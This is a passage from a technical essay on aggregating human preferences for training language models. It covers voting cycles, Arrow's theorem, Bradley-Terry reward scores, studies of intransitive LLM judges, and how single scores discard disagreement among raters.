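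When there are no ties, checking for cycles of three is enough to tell whether any cycle exists. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle. The same step shortens any longer cycle.

The theorem assumes that each annotator strictly ranks all n outputs and that the rankings are independent draws from the same distribution. This distribution can be uniform, as in the calculations above, or follow a Luce model, which gives each output a positive weight. The model draws an annotator's first choice at random, with each output's chance proportional to its weight, and draws each later choice the same way from the remaining outputs. The weights must stay within fixed limits as n grows, so no output can be overwhelmingly better than the rest.

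Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but the theorem supports this less strongly than it seems to. Under the Luce model, the chance that an annotator ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithms of the weights as scores, so a single score per output describes the whole population's pairwise choices perfectly. Cycles appear because a few annotators are a small sample of that population.

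Suppose outputs A, B and C have weights of 3, 1.5 and 1, which give the same odds as the scores in the first section. Three annotators then produce a cycle about 3.2% of the time, and 101 annotators less than 0.1% of the time. If the weights are equal, adding annotators does not remove the cycles, but it shrinks the majorities behind them towards 50%. The theorem therefore matters mainly for small panels. Cycles that persist in a large population require a pattern of disagreement like the one in Condorcet's table, which the Luce model cannot produce.

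Annotators also rank far fewer outputs than the theorem assumes, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at most nine outputs at a time.

### A winner above the cycle

A Condorcet winner can exist even when other outputs form a cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the first output beats the second with 51% of the votes, the second beats the third with 51%, and the third beats the first with 54%. A fourth output beats all three, with 53%, 52% and 51%. No ranking of the four agrees with every majority, but a system that needs only one output can choose the fourth and ignore the cycle among the others.

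Conversely, if there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Every output then loses to at least one other, so a path that starts at any output and keeps moving to one that beats the current output never ends. Because the number of outputs is finite, the path must eventually return to one it has already visited.

Under the theorem's assumptions, a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as the number of outputs n grows, but much more slowly than a cycle becomes likely. With three annotators, the probability of a winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many outputs. With larger odd numbers of annotators, the rate gets closer to 1/n. When there is no winner, a training method that works directly with pairwise preferences can settle on a mixture of outputs, as a later section explains.

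### Benchmark measures as voters

Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles among criteria in the published results of HELM, a project that evaluates language models on several measures at once. They used its results on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, for 23 models. Each measure acted as a voter, and one model beat another if it did better on more of the measures. In formal logic, three of the models had these results:

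| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Shorter times and answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

The researchers found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they had many chances to find one. They searched all 20 sets of three measures out of six, and 22 models can form 1,540 trios. There could therefore be about 30,000 combinations per subject, and a subject counted if any of them produced a cycle.

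Their other experiments show that such cycles are fairly common when the criteria conflict but almost absent when they measure nearly the same thing. They took 83 selections of three to nine models and 42 combinations of measures, and checked each one on every subject. Majorities gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same sizes. But four of the six measures were slightly different ways of scoring accuracy, so they nearly always agreed. Among sets of three measures, the ranking was always consistent when all three measured accuracy, but it was consistent in only 80.8% of cases when one accuracy measure was combined with time and length.

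Many of these cycles don't affect first place. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tasks, the researchers compared seven simpler algorithms by accuracy, training time and running time. Majorities gave a full ranking on 40 of the 80 datasets. Another 21 datasets had a cycle, but one algorithm still beat all the others.

### Arrow's theorem

Some other ways of combining rankings never produce cycles. Averaging each option's ranks, for example, always gives a ranking, possibly with ties, but adding an option can reverse the order of two others. For each of the 57 MMLU subjects, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added another model and ranked them again. In 44 subjects, an addition of this kind reversed the order of two of the original models.

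In high school world history, for instance, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until Llama 2 joined the list. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. It therefore moved Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-3.5, down a place in the speed ranking, and GPT-3.5 then ranked above Claude 3 Opus overall.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every method has some problem of this sort. His conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out, are:

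- The method works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The result is always a complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail.

With at least three options and at least two people, no method satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second because it can produce Condorcet's cycles. Averaging ranks fails the fourth, which is why Llama 2 could change the order of two other models. Fitted reward scores also always produce a ranking, so they must fail at least one of the other conditions.

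Arrow allowed the method to use only people's rankings, not how strongly they felt, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen later showed that information about strength does not help unless it can be compared between people. If annotators graded outputs on a common scale, averaging their grades would not produce a cycle, and adding an output would not change the order of the others. But a grade of 4 would have to mean the same thing to every annotator, and this difficulty led Chatbot Arena's developers to use pairwise votes.

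### Leaving some pairs unranked

Another response to the theorem is to accept a partial order as the result. Under the *strong Pareto rule*, one output ranks at least as high as another exactly when everyone finds it at least as good. This rule never produces a cycle, because if everyone finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, everyone also finds A at least as good as C.

The drawback of requiring unanimity is that one dissenter leaves a pair unranked. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time. At that rate, three annotators forced to choose would be unanimous on about 60% of pairs. Ten would be unanimous on only about 17% if every pair were equally contentious, and on somewhat more if some pairs were easier than others. Requiring unanimity among criteria instead of people gives the Pareto ordering described earlier.

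Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, showed that there is little scope for a method that ranks more pairs and still shares power widely. He kept Arrow's requirements of transitivity, unanimity, unrestricted individual rankings and independence of other options, but allowed the collective ranking to be incomplete. Any such method must have an *oligarchy*, a group whose members can determine the collective ranking of any two options by agreeing on which they prefer. If any two members have opposite preferences, the pair stays unranked.

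The proof starts from the smallest group that always gets its way when its members agree. Suppose this group consists of two annotators, Ana and Ben. Ana ranks A first, then C, then B. Ben ranks B first, then A, then C. Everyone else prefers C to B.

Ana and Ben both prefer A to C, so the collective ranking puts A above C. If it also put B above A or level with it, transitivity would put B above C. But Ben is the only person who prefers B to C, so he would have overruled everyone else. Under the other conditions, anyone who can do that for one pair can do it for every pair, so Ben alone would be a smaller group that always gets its way, which contradicts the starting assumption.

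The collective ranking therefore can't put B level with or above A when Ana prefers A. Likewise, it can't put A level with or above B when Ben prefers B. Since they disagree, it must leave the pair unranked. If the ranking had to be complete, it couldn't do this, and the smallest group could have only one member, who is the dictator of Arrow's theorem.

A developer who wants more pairs ranked must therefore give the deciding power to fewer people. A single dictator ranks almost every pair, but the method then ignores everyone else whenever she has a preference. If the method must treat all annotators alike, the oligarchy has to include everyone. Weymark showed that if the unanimity condition is also made slightly stronger, the only possible method is the strong Pareto rule.

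Calling the disputed pairs ties does not avoid the problem. Sen studied such a rule, the *Pareto extension rule*, which ranks one option above another in the same cases as the strong Pareto rule but treats options that people disagree about as equally good. Suppose all the annotators prefer A+ to A but disagree about how B compares with either. The rule then ties B with both A+ and A, although A+ ranks above A. This pattern is the sign of incomparability in the small-improvement test, so the ties cannot mean that the outputs are equally good.

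An even weaker requirement is that the collective preferences contain no cycle, whether or not ties are transitive. Blair and Pollak (1982) found that when there are more options than people, this requirement still gives someone a veto over a minimum number of pairs. The share of pairs that some individual can veto approaches 100% as the number of options grows. A project with a few dozen annotators and a practically unlimited supply of outputs is close to that limit.

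### When people's own rankings are partial

Arrow and Weymark both assumed that each person can rank every pair. Pini and colleagues dropped this assumption. They call someone a *weak dictator* if, whenever she prefers A to B, the collective ranking either ranks A above B or leaves the pair unranked. Everyone is a weak dictator under the Pareto rule, but this does not let anyone impose a preference on the others.

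They proved that a method must have at least one weak dictator if it respects unanimity, treats each pair independently, and always produces a result in which the top options are all tied or the bottom options are all tied. A result with a single best output, for example, meets the last requirement. So letting annotators say they cannot rank a pair does not by itself avoid Arrow's problem.

Majority voting can still work for some combinations of partial rankings. In the version that Pini and colleagues study, A beats B only if more people prefer A than prefer B or cannot rank the pair combined. If five annotators prefer A, three prefer B and two cannot choose, the pair stays unranked. If the two undecided answers were discarded, as Arena does with skipped comparisons, A would win five to three.

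This version can fail to be transitive even without a cycle. Suppose one annotator ranks A above B above C. A second prefers A to B but cannot rank C against either, and a third prefers B to C but cannot rank A against either. Two of the three prefer A to B, and two prefer B to C, but only one prefers A to C, so the majority leaves A and C unranked.

Pini and colleagues extended Sen's condition to rule out both kinds of failure. Their version requires people's rankings to meet Sen's condition no matter how the gaps are filled. The majority result is then transitive and has no weak dictator. They expect this to be useful when annotators have similar preferences and leave few pairs unranked, but annotators facing hard choices between candid and gentle advice are likely to have different preferences and leave many pairs unranked.

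## How often comparisons of model outputs form cycles

Comparisons of model outputs can form cycles in three settings, and the rate in one is a poor guide to the rates in the others. A single judge comparing three outputs for the woman with the ageing father may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When many judges compare those same outputs, a majority may prefer A to B, a majority B to C, and a majority C to A. On a leaderboard that averages votes over thousands of prompts, model X may usually beat Y, Y usually beat Z, and Z usually beat X.

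Models can form a cycle overall even if their outputs don't form one on any single prompt. Suppose a third of prompts ask for code, a third for stories and a third for maths. All annotators rank the models X, Y, Z on code, Y, Z, X on stories and Z, X, Y on maths. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two thirds of prompts. This is Condorcet's pattern with kinds of prompt in place of annotators. Cycles on single prompts can also disappear when judgments are averaged across prompts, because consistent judgments outnumber them or because the cycles run in opposite directions.

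Arena's votes provide evidence only about whole models. A single visitor compares each pair of answers, so the votes can't show whether outputs form a cycle.

### Votes on whole models

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Lanctot, Larson and colleagues applied voting methods to 33,000 Arena conversations with 20 models. GPT-4 beat all 19 others, and each of the next four models beat every model below it. Three lower-ranked models formed a cycle, in which RWKV-4-Raven beat ChatGLM by 20 votes, ChatGLM beat GPT4All by 2, and GPT4All beat RWKV-4-Raven by 2.

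The margins they publish for the nine lowest-ranked models contain three more cycles, and all four depend on ChatGLM's two-vote lead over GPT4All. If one voter had picked GPT4All instead of ChatGLM, the two would have tied and all four cycles would have disappeared. A count of cycles can therefore greatly exaggerate how far a set of comparisons is from a ranking, as Regenwetter and colleagues warned about individual choices.

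In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) try to find the best model cheaply through paired comparisons. Their method needs a Condorcet winner. All seven sets of human votes they checked had one, but four also contained a cycle.

| Votes | Condorcet winner | Example of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Llama 4 Maverick | None |
| Arena, search | Perplexity Reasoning Pro | None |
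| Arena, questions about images | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Arena, image generation | Model A (names withheld) | Models B, D, C |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | GPT-4 | RWKV-4-Raven, ChatGLM, GPT4All |
| TIGER-Lab, image generation | Playground v2.5 | None |
| TIGER-Lab, video generation | StableVideoDiffusion | AnimateDiff, VideoCrafter2, T2V-Turbo |

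Lanctot and colleagues had already found the cycle in the Chatbot Arena conversations, apparently in the same data, so it isn't independent evidence. The other cycles may be due to chance, which would put three equally good models in a cycle a quarter of the time. In Arena's image-generation votes, model B beat D 52% of the time, D beat C 52% and C beat B 51%. Distinguishing 52% from 50% with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 votes on a pair, and Gharat and colleagues report no significance test.

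All seven sets also violated a stricter condition, *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A beats D and D beats C in most votes, A's win rate against C should be at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. In the image-generation votes, A beat D 63% of the time and D beat C 52% of the time, so A should have beaten C at least 63% of the time, but it did so only 60% of the time. These three results don't form a cycle, because the ranking A, D, C agrees with every majority. But the Bradley-Terry model implies the stricter condition, so it can't reproduce these percentages exactly. Some of the violations in the seven sets may be sampling error.

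### One LLM judge and one prompt

Evidence about single prompts is easier to collect from an LLM judge, a language model that compares outputs in place of a person, because researchers can show it the same three outputs as often as they like. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge outputs for the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. They measured a judge's preference as the probability it gave to naming one output rather than the other. They asked for each comparison twice with the outputs in each order and averaged the four answers.

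They treated any average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, which has a large effect on the results. Three comparisons that can each be a win, a loss or a tie have 27 possible outcomes. Fourteen of these violate transitivity, but only two are cycles. The other 12 involve ties, and some are harmless, such as the pattern that Luce's semiorder produced with the three drafts of output B.

The researchers repeated the analysis without the tie range. An average of exactly 50% is rare, so almost all the remaining violations are cycles. The table gives both rates as percentages of the 805 instructions.

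| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo: all violations | GPT-4-Turbo: cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo: all violations | GPT-3.5-Turbo: cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (far apart) | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (first two close) | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

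GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles when the models were similar in quality. The counts are small, from 2 of 805 instructions in the first row to 23 in the last, but the same trend appeared when the researchers examined every trio from a pool of 20 models.

Xu and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, as more intransitive than GPT-4-Turbo, but this is mainly true of violations that involve ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed cycles more often than GPT-4-Turbo's in two rows of results and less often in the other two. It chose largely by the position of the outputs, so averaging over both orders left many of its preferences near 50%.

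Their second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, avoids sharp cut-offs. It uses two of the three preferences to predict the third with the Bradley-Terry formula, then measures how far the prediction is from the judge's actual preference. GPT-4-Turbo's average deviation rose from 0.112 for the models far apart to 0.143 for the three close ones, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's stayed around 0.26.

This measures departures from Bradley-Terry rather than from transitivity. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each 90% of the time, the ranking is clearly A, B, C. But Bradley-Terry predicts that the judge will prefer A to C about 99% of the time, so the judge's deviation is positive.

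### How position bias creates a cycle

Many LLM judges have a position bias, a tendency to favour the output in a particular place. Suppose a judge rates A at 6, B at 5 and C at 4, but adds 1.5 points to whichever output comes first. If B comes before A, the judge picks B by 6.5 to 6. If C comes before B, it picks C by 5.5 to 5. It picks A over C in either order, because A's rating is 2 points higher. These three choices form a cycle, although the judge's ratings rank A first, B second and C third.

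The bias can reverse a comparison only when the two outputs are close, which helps explain why similar models produce more cycles. Showing each pair in both orders removes this kind of cycle. If the judge only names a winner, A and B now tie, B and C tie, and A still beats C. If the judge gives probabilities, averaging them over the two orders usually recovers the ranking.

Showing both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, compared with choosing an order at random. The reduction was smallest for the three closest models. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, violations rose slightly because averaging the two orders created so many ties.

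When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three closest models, all three of its preferences stayed the same after the order of the outputs changed on only 217 of the 805 instructions. Its preferences violated transitivity on one of these 217 (0.5%) and on 67 of the other 588 (11%). This difference probably overstates the effect of position bias, because preferences are most likely to stay the same when the outputs clearly differ in quality, and such outputs should produce fewer cycles anyway.

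Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause and that the judge's own criteria may also produce cycles. A single instruction is weak evidence for this, but their tests of other prompts add some support. When GPT-4-Turbo had to reason in writing before choosing, changing the order of the outputs altered its preferences less often, yet violations rose from 68 to 153. Without the tie range, they rose from 23 to 47.

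Adding a checklist of criteria and an option to declare a tie raised the total to 193. Ten of these were among the 181 instructions where changing the order made no difference, so position bias can't easily explain them, although some may involve ties rather than cycles. The results with written reasoning may be more relevant to newer judges, which often reason before they answer.

### From single prompts to rankings

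These cycles had almost no effect on average win rates. When GPT-4-Turbo compared all 20 models in both orders, none of the 1,140 possible trios formed a cycle. When the researchers kept only one judgment per comparison, with the outputs in random order, one cycle appeared, in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

Rankings were unstable even without cycles. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model. The researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions.

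Changing the baseline can reorder two models even when there is no cycle. Suppose X beats Y 51% of the time, but X beats the baseline 70% of the time and Y beats it 72%. Y then ranks above X, although X wins their direct comparison. Strong stochastic transitivity would rule this out, so a benchmark with a fixed baseline depends on that stricter condition as well as on the absence of cycles.

As a remedy, the researchers compared every model with every other and fit Bradley-Terry scores to all the results. With an adjustment for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%.

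### Other judges and a different denominator

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three language models as judges of long answers to questions. They ran each comparison three times and took the majority answer. The rate of transitivity violations was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These rates count only cycles, but they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4-Turbo's 0.25 to 2.86%. Jahan and colleagues call a trio "not testable" if B beats both A and C, since the remaining comparison can't create a cycle. They seem to leave such trios out of the total. If they also leave out trios where B loses both comparisons, the total includes every cycle but only those consistent trios that rank B in the middle, which are a third of all consistent trios if the labels A, B and C are arbitrary.

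If a share c of all trios are cycles, the reported rate under these assumptions is

r = c / [c + (1 − c)/3]

The three reported rates imply that about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all trios form cycles. A judge that chose at random would have a reported rate of 50%, with 25% of all trios forming cycles.

Position bias may account for some of the difference in how often the judges produce cycles. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting human choices rose by half a percentage point, while Llama's fell by 1.7 points and Gemini's by 2.0. Llama and Gemini also produced more cycles than GPT-4o. This is only suggestive, because there are just three judges and a judge can change many of its answers without becoming less accurate overall.

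LFQA-HP-1M also contains 1.3 million human preferences, but most of them can't be used to calculate a comparable rate of cycles for people. They come largely from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the dataset treats one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. Comparisons derived from a single score can't form a cycle, even if the voters' own preferences do.

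### Several rankings in one model

A violation rate doesn't show whether a judge has cyclic preferences or merely answers inconsistently. To separate the two, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a test that allows for random variation. They repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between pairs of items, using four wordings of the prompt and showing each pair in both orders. The items were jokes, people in traffic dilemmas, cities and radioactive isotopes rather than model outputs.

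Their test ranks the items by average win rate, then takes every trio i, j, k in that order. If p(i, j) is the share of times the model chose i over j, the trio's shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity is

max(0, max(p(i, j), p(j, k)) − p(i, k))

For example, if i is chosen over j 70% of the time, j over k 60% of the time and i over k 55% of the time, the shortfall is 15 points. The researchers averaged the shortfall over all trios and compared it with simulated data in which choices depended only on the difference between two scores. In nearly all cases, the models' shortfalls were too large to be explained by sampling error, and the result held when the researchers fixed the wording and the order.

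Some of the violations were cycles. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores and rate of random answers, similar to the mixture model that Regenwetter and colleagues proposed for people. To guard against overfitting, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single set of scores in most cases, with the largest gains on the traffic dilemmas and the isotopes.

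A model that uses more than one ranking doesn't necessarily have more than one set of values. For example, when asked which of two cities was larger, DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to switch between rankings of 50 cities, some of which placed Denver third and one of which placed it 41st. Of the trios that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all trios.

Chawla and colleagues' test rules out a single score per item combined with the same kind of random error on every pair. It doesn't establish their broader claim that no single ordering can explain the models' choices. A single ranking can also violate strong stochastic transitivity if some pairs are easier to compare than others, as A and A+ are easier than A and B. The mixture's better predictions don't establish the broader claim either, because the researchers didn't compare the mixture with a single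 ranking whose errors vary from pair to pair.

### Why these rates do not apply to people

The rates depend heavily on the judge and the measure, so no single figure for LLM judges would hold for people. LLM judges also make different errors from people. Researchers usually set a judge to give its most probable answer, so it tends to repeat its mistakes, and asking again does less to separate errors from preferences than it does with people. The order of the answers can also strongly affect an LLM judge. In comparisons of the three closest models, GPT-4-Turbo's preference changed with the order in about 40% of cases. People have a position bias too, which Arena corrects for, but it may not be as strong.

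A judge model also learns from the writing and ratings of many people. If it switches between several rankings, its answers may resemble a crowd's more than one person's. Agreement with people on single comparisons doesn't show that a judge's choices form the same cycles as theirs. The three judges in LFQA-HP-1M matched the human choice 68 to 69% of the time, about as often as human raters agree with one another, but the remaining disagreements could still produce different cycles.

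To measure how often people's judgments form cycles, researchers would need to show the same person at least three outputs for one prompt, in every possible pair, and ask about each pair more than once. They should swap left and right between repetitions, space the repetitions well apart, and let the person report a tie or say that they can't rank a pair.

The study needn't be large. If each person answered every question twice, 1,000 trios would take 6,000 comparisons. If 3% of trios were truly cyclic, researchers could expect to find about 30 cycles and estimate the rate with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point, before any correction for mistakes. The trios should include both similar and very different outputs, because people's cycles might appear on different trios from GPT-4-Turbo's. GPT-4-Turbo produced most of its cycles when judging similar models, but people had more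 trouble ranking gambles that were far apart.

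## What a single score keeps and discards

The Bradley-Terry fit returns one number per output, even if people's choices contain cycles, disagreements or pairs that nobody could rank. Two outputs can therefore get equal scores for different reasons.

### Five ways to get a score gap of zero

Suppose raters must choose between outputs A and B, and pick at random if they have no preference. The fit gives A and B the same score in each of these five situations.

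| Situation | A chosen over B | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are the same text | 50% | The texts themselves |
| People find A and B equally good | 50% | A slightly improved A usually beats B |
| People cannot rank A and B | 50% | A slightly improved A still wins only about half the time, and each person's answers vary when she repeats the choice |
| Half the public firmly prefers A and half firmly prefers B | 50% | A slightly improved A still wins only about half the time, but each person repeats her answer |
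| A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one | 67% | The percentages for all three pairs |

The first four situations produce identical pooled choices between A and B, so no method could distinguish these situations using those totals alone. The tie models described earlier would help only partly, because people might press "tie" in any of the first three.

The data contain evidence of the symmetric cycle, but the fit discards it. Each output wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three get the same score. They also get the same score when everyone agrees about every pair. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three labels, one for each step of a cycle, where the fit assigns all three outputs the same reward.

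### Fitting scores to an uneven cycle

Now suppose people compare each pair equally often, and choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and C over A 60%.

At the scores that best fit the data, each output's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. Otherwise, raising or lowering its score would reduce the loss. If each pair meets once, A can expect 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 wins, B 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, and C 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. B is therefore halfway between the other two. If A's score is s, B's is 0 and C's is −s, then A's predicted wins must satisfy

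1 / (1 + e^(−s)) + 1 / (1 + e^(−2s)) = 1.3

which gives s of about 0.42. The fitted model then makes these predictions:

| Comparison | People's choices | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 60% |
| B over C | 90% | 60% |
| A over C | 40% | 70% |

The order A, B, C is a reasonable compromise, because any ranking must contradict at least one of the three majorities and this one contradicts the smallest. The predicted percentages are poor, however. Their average loss is about 0.65, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% on every pair and 0.44 for predicting the true percentages. The fit also has to understate the two strong preferences to limit its error on A against C.

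### Separating the ranking from the cycle

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents a method, now called HodgeRank, that measures how much of a set of comparisons a ranking can explain. One version starts from log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose one option over the other. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two options' scores.

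The log-odds in the example are ln 9 = 2.20 for A over B, 2.20 for B over C, and ln 1.5 = 0.41 for C over A. If these were differences between scores, they would sum to zero around the loop, but they sum to 4.80. Jiang and colleagues call this sum the *curl*, a term from vector calculus. Dividing it equally among the three comparisons gives each a cyclic remainder of 1.60, and subtracting that from each log-odds value leaves the ranking part.

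| Comparison | Log-odds in the data | Ranking part | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| B over C | 2.20 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −1.19 | 1.60 |

The ranking part corresponds to scores of 0.60, 0 and −0.60, which minimise the sum of squared errors in the log-odds. The cyclic remainder is the error these scores leave, and it accounts for about 78% of the sum of squared log-odds in this example and 100% in the symmetric cycle. The scores differ from the Bradley-Terry fit's 0.42, 0 and −0.42 because the two methods measure error differently.

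The remainder, like Xu and colleagues' deviation measure, captures any departure from Bradley-Terry, not only cycles. It is 0.73 for each comparison in the earlier example, where a judge makes each of three consistent choices 90% of the time.

When some pairs have not been compared, every set of three options may look consistent while a longer loop does not. Jiang and colleagues' full method separates these longer loops from inconsistencies among three options. For example, diners' combined preferences might form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, even though nearly all diners prefer caviar to any of them. The ranking is then reliable in placing caviar first but not in ordering the fast foods.

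*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) builds statistical tests on the same decomposition. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a reward model that stores both parts. The next section discusses this approach.

### An exchange rate that nobody gave

Jiang and colleagues compare a single score to money. One list of prices can reproduce all the exchange rates between goods only if trading in a loop back to the first good brings no profit. In the uneven cycle, the odds around the loop multiply to 9 × 9 × 1.5 = 121.5, whereas consistent scores would give 1. Fitting a single score to these judgments still produces a score for each output, but those scores cannot reproduce all three odds.

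A single score also fixes the relative weight of qualities that people could not weigh against each other. The woman with the ageing father gives output A 3 points for practicality and 1 for gentleness, and output B the reverse. Suppose a reward model scores each output by a weighted sum of the two qualities. If raters split evenly between A and B, the two weights must be equal, so a point of practicality counts exactly as much as a point of gentleness.

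A and B each score 4 when both weights are 1. A blunt output with 4.5 points for practicality and none for gentleness scores 4.5, so the reward model ranks it first. The woman would accept any weight on practicality from 0.3 to 0.7. The blunt output is worse than both A and B at 0.3 but better than both at 0.7, so she can't rank it against either.

Training magnifies the difference. Under the standard objective, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain, the best language model for a given reward satisfies

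new odds of A against B = old odds × e^((s(A) − s(B))/β)

where the odds compare how likely the language model is to write each output, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β = 0.1, the blunt output's lead of 0.5 multiplies its odds against A by e^5, or about 148. If two scores are equal, training leaves the odds where they were. The language model will then go on favouring whichever output it originally favoured, whether people found the two identical or disagreed bitterly about them.

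### How the score combines different people

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is judging or which instructions they received. It proves that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to be compared, Bradley-Terry ranks outputs by their average chance of winning against the alternatives. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule.

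This is because each output's predicted and actual win totals match. If A has a higher score than B, the model gives A a better chance against every opponent, so A's predicted total is higher, and therefore so is its actual total.

An output can beat every rival more than half the time and still not get the top score, if the score is average win rate. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, but its average win rate is 53%, compared with 72% for B.

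The rule also ignores how much a choice matters to each person. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its mostly wealthy customers. The wealthy customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose four in five customers are wealthy and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while each of the others gains 20. Mentioning the grant adds 3.2 units per customer on average, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out.

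A bland output can beat one that some people value highly. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups judging summaries. Their example assigns these values:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If each person's choices follow Bradley-Terry, the medium summary wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others and gets the highest score, although its average value is 1 and theirs is 1.33. Whether this ranking is a mistake depends on how much weight strong preferences should have. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

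The choice of comparisons also affects the ranking. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group values them at 3, 9 and 4. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, the second response gets the top score, but at 4% the first does. The groups' preferences are the same in both cases, and more data would not remove the difference.

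These problems would disappear in some populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the score ranks outputs by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output, independently. When this condition fails, no method, including Bradley-Terry, can always recover the order of average values from anonymous comparisons alone.

They also tested a real case of hidden context. In Anthropic's public dataset, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but the reward model isn't given which criterion each rater used. They trained reward models on each kind of label and on both together, then tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

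| Training labels | Scored the harmful response above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A harmful answer can be very helpful to the person who asked, so the combined score obscures the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. When the researchers trained a model to predict a range of possible scores and judged each response by the low end of its range, the model favoured the harmful response on only 13.4% of the prompts. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two percentage points below the single score's. This suggests the single score discarded useful information about which responses were contested.

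### Reversing a unanimous preference

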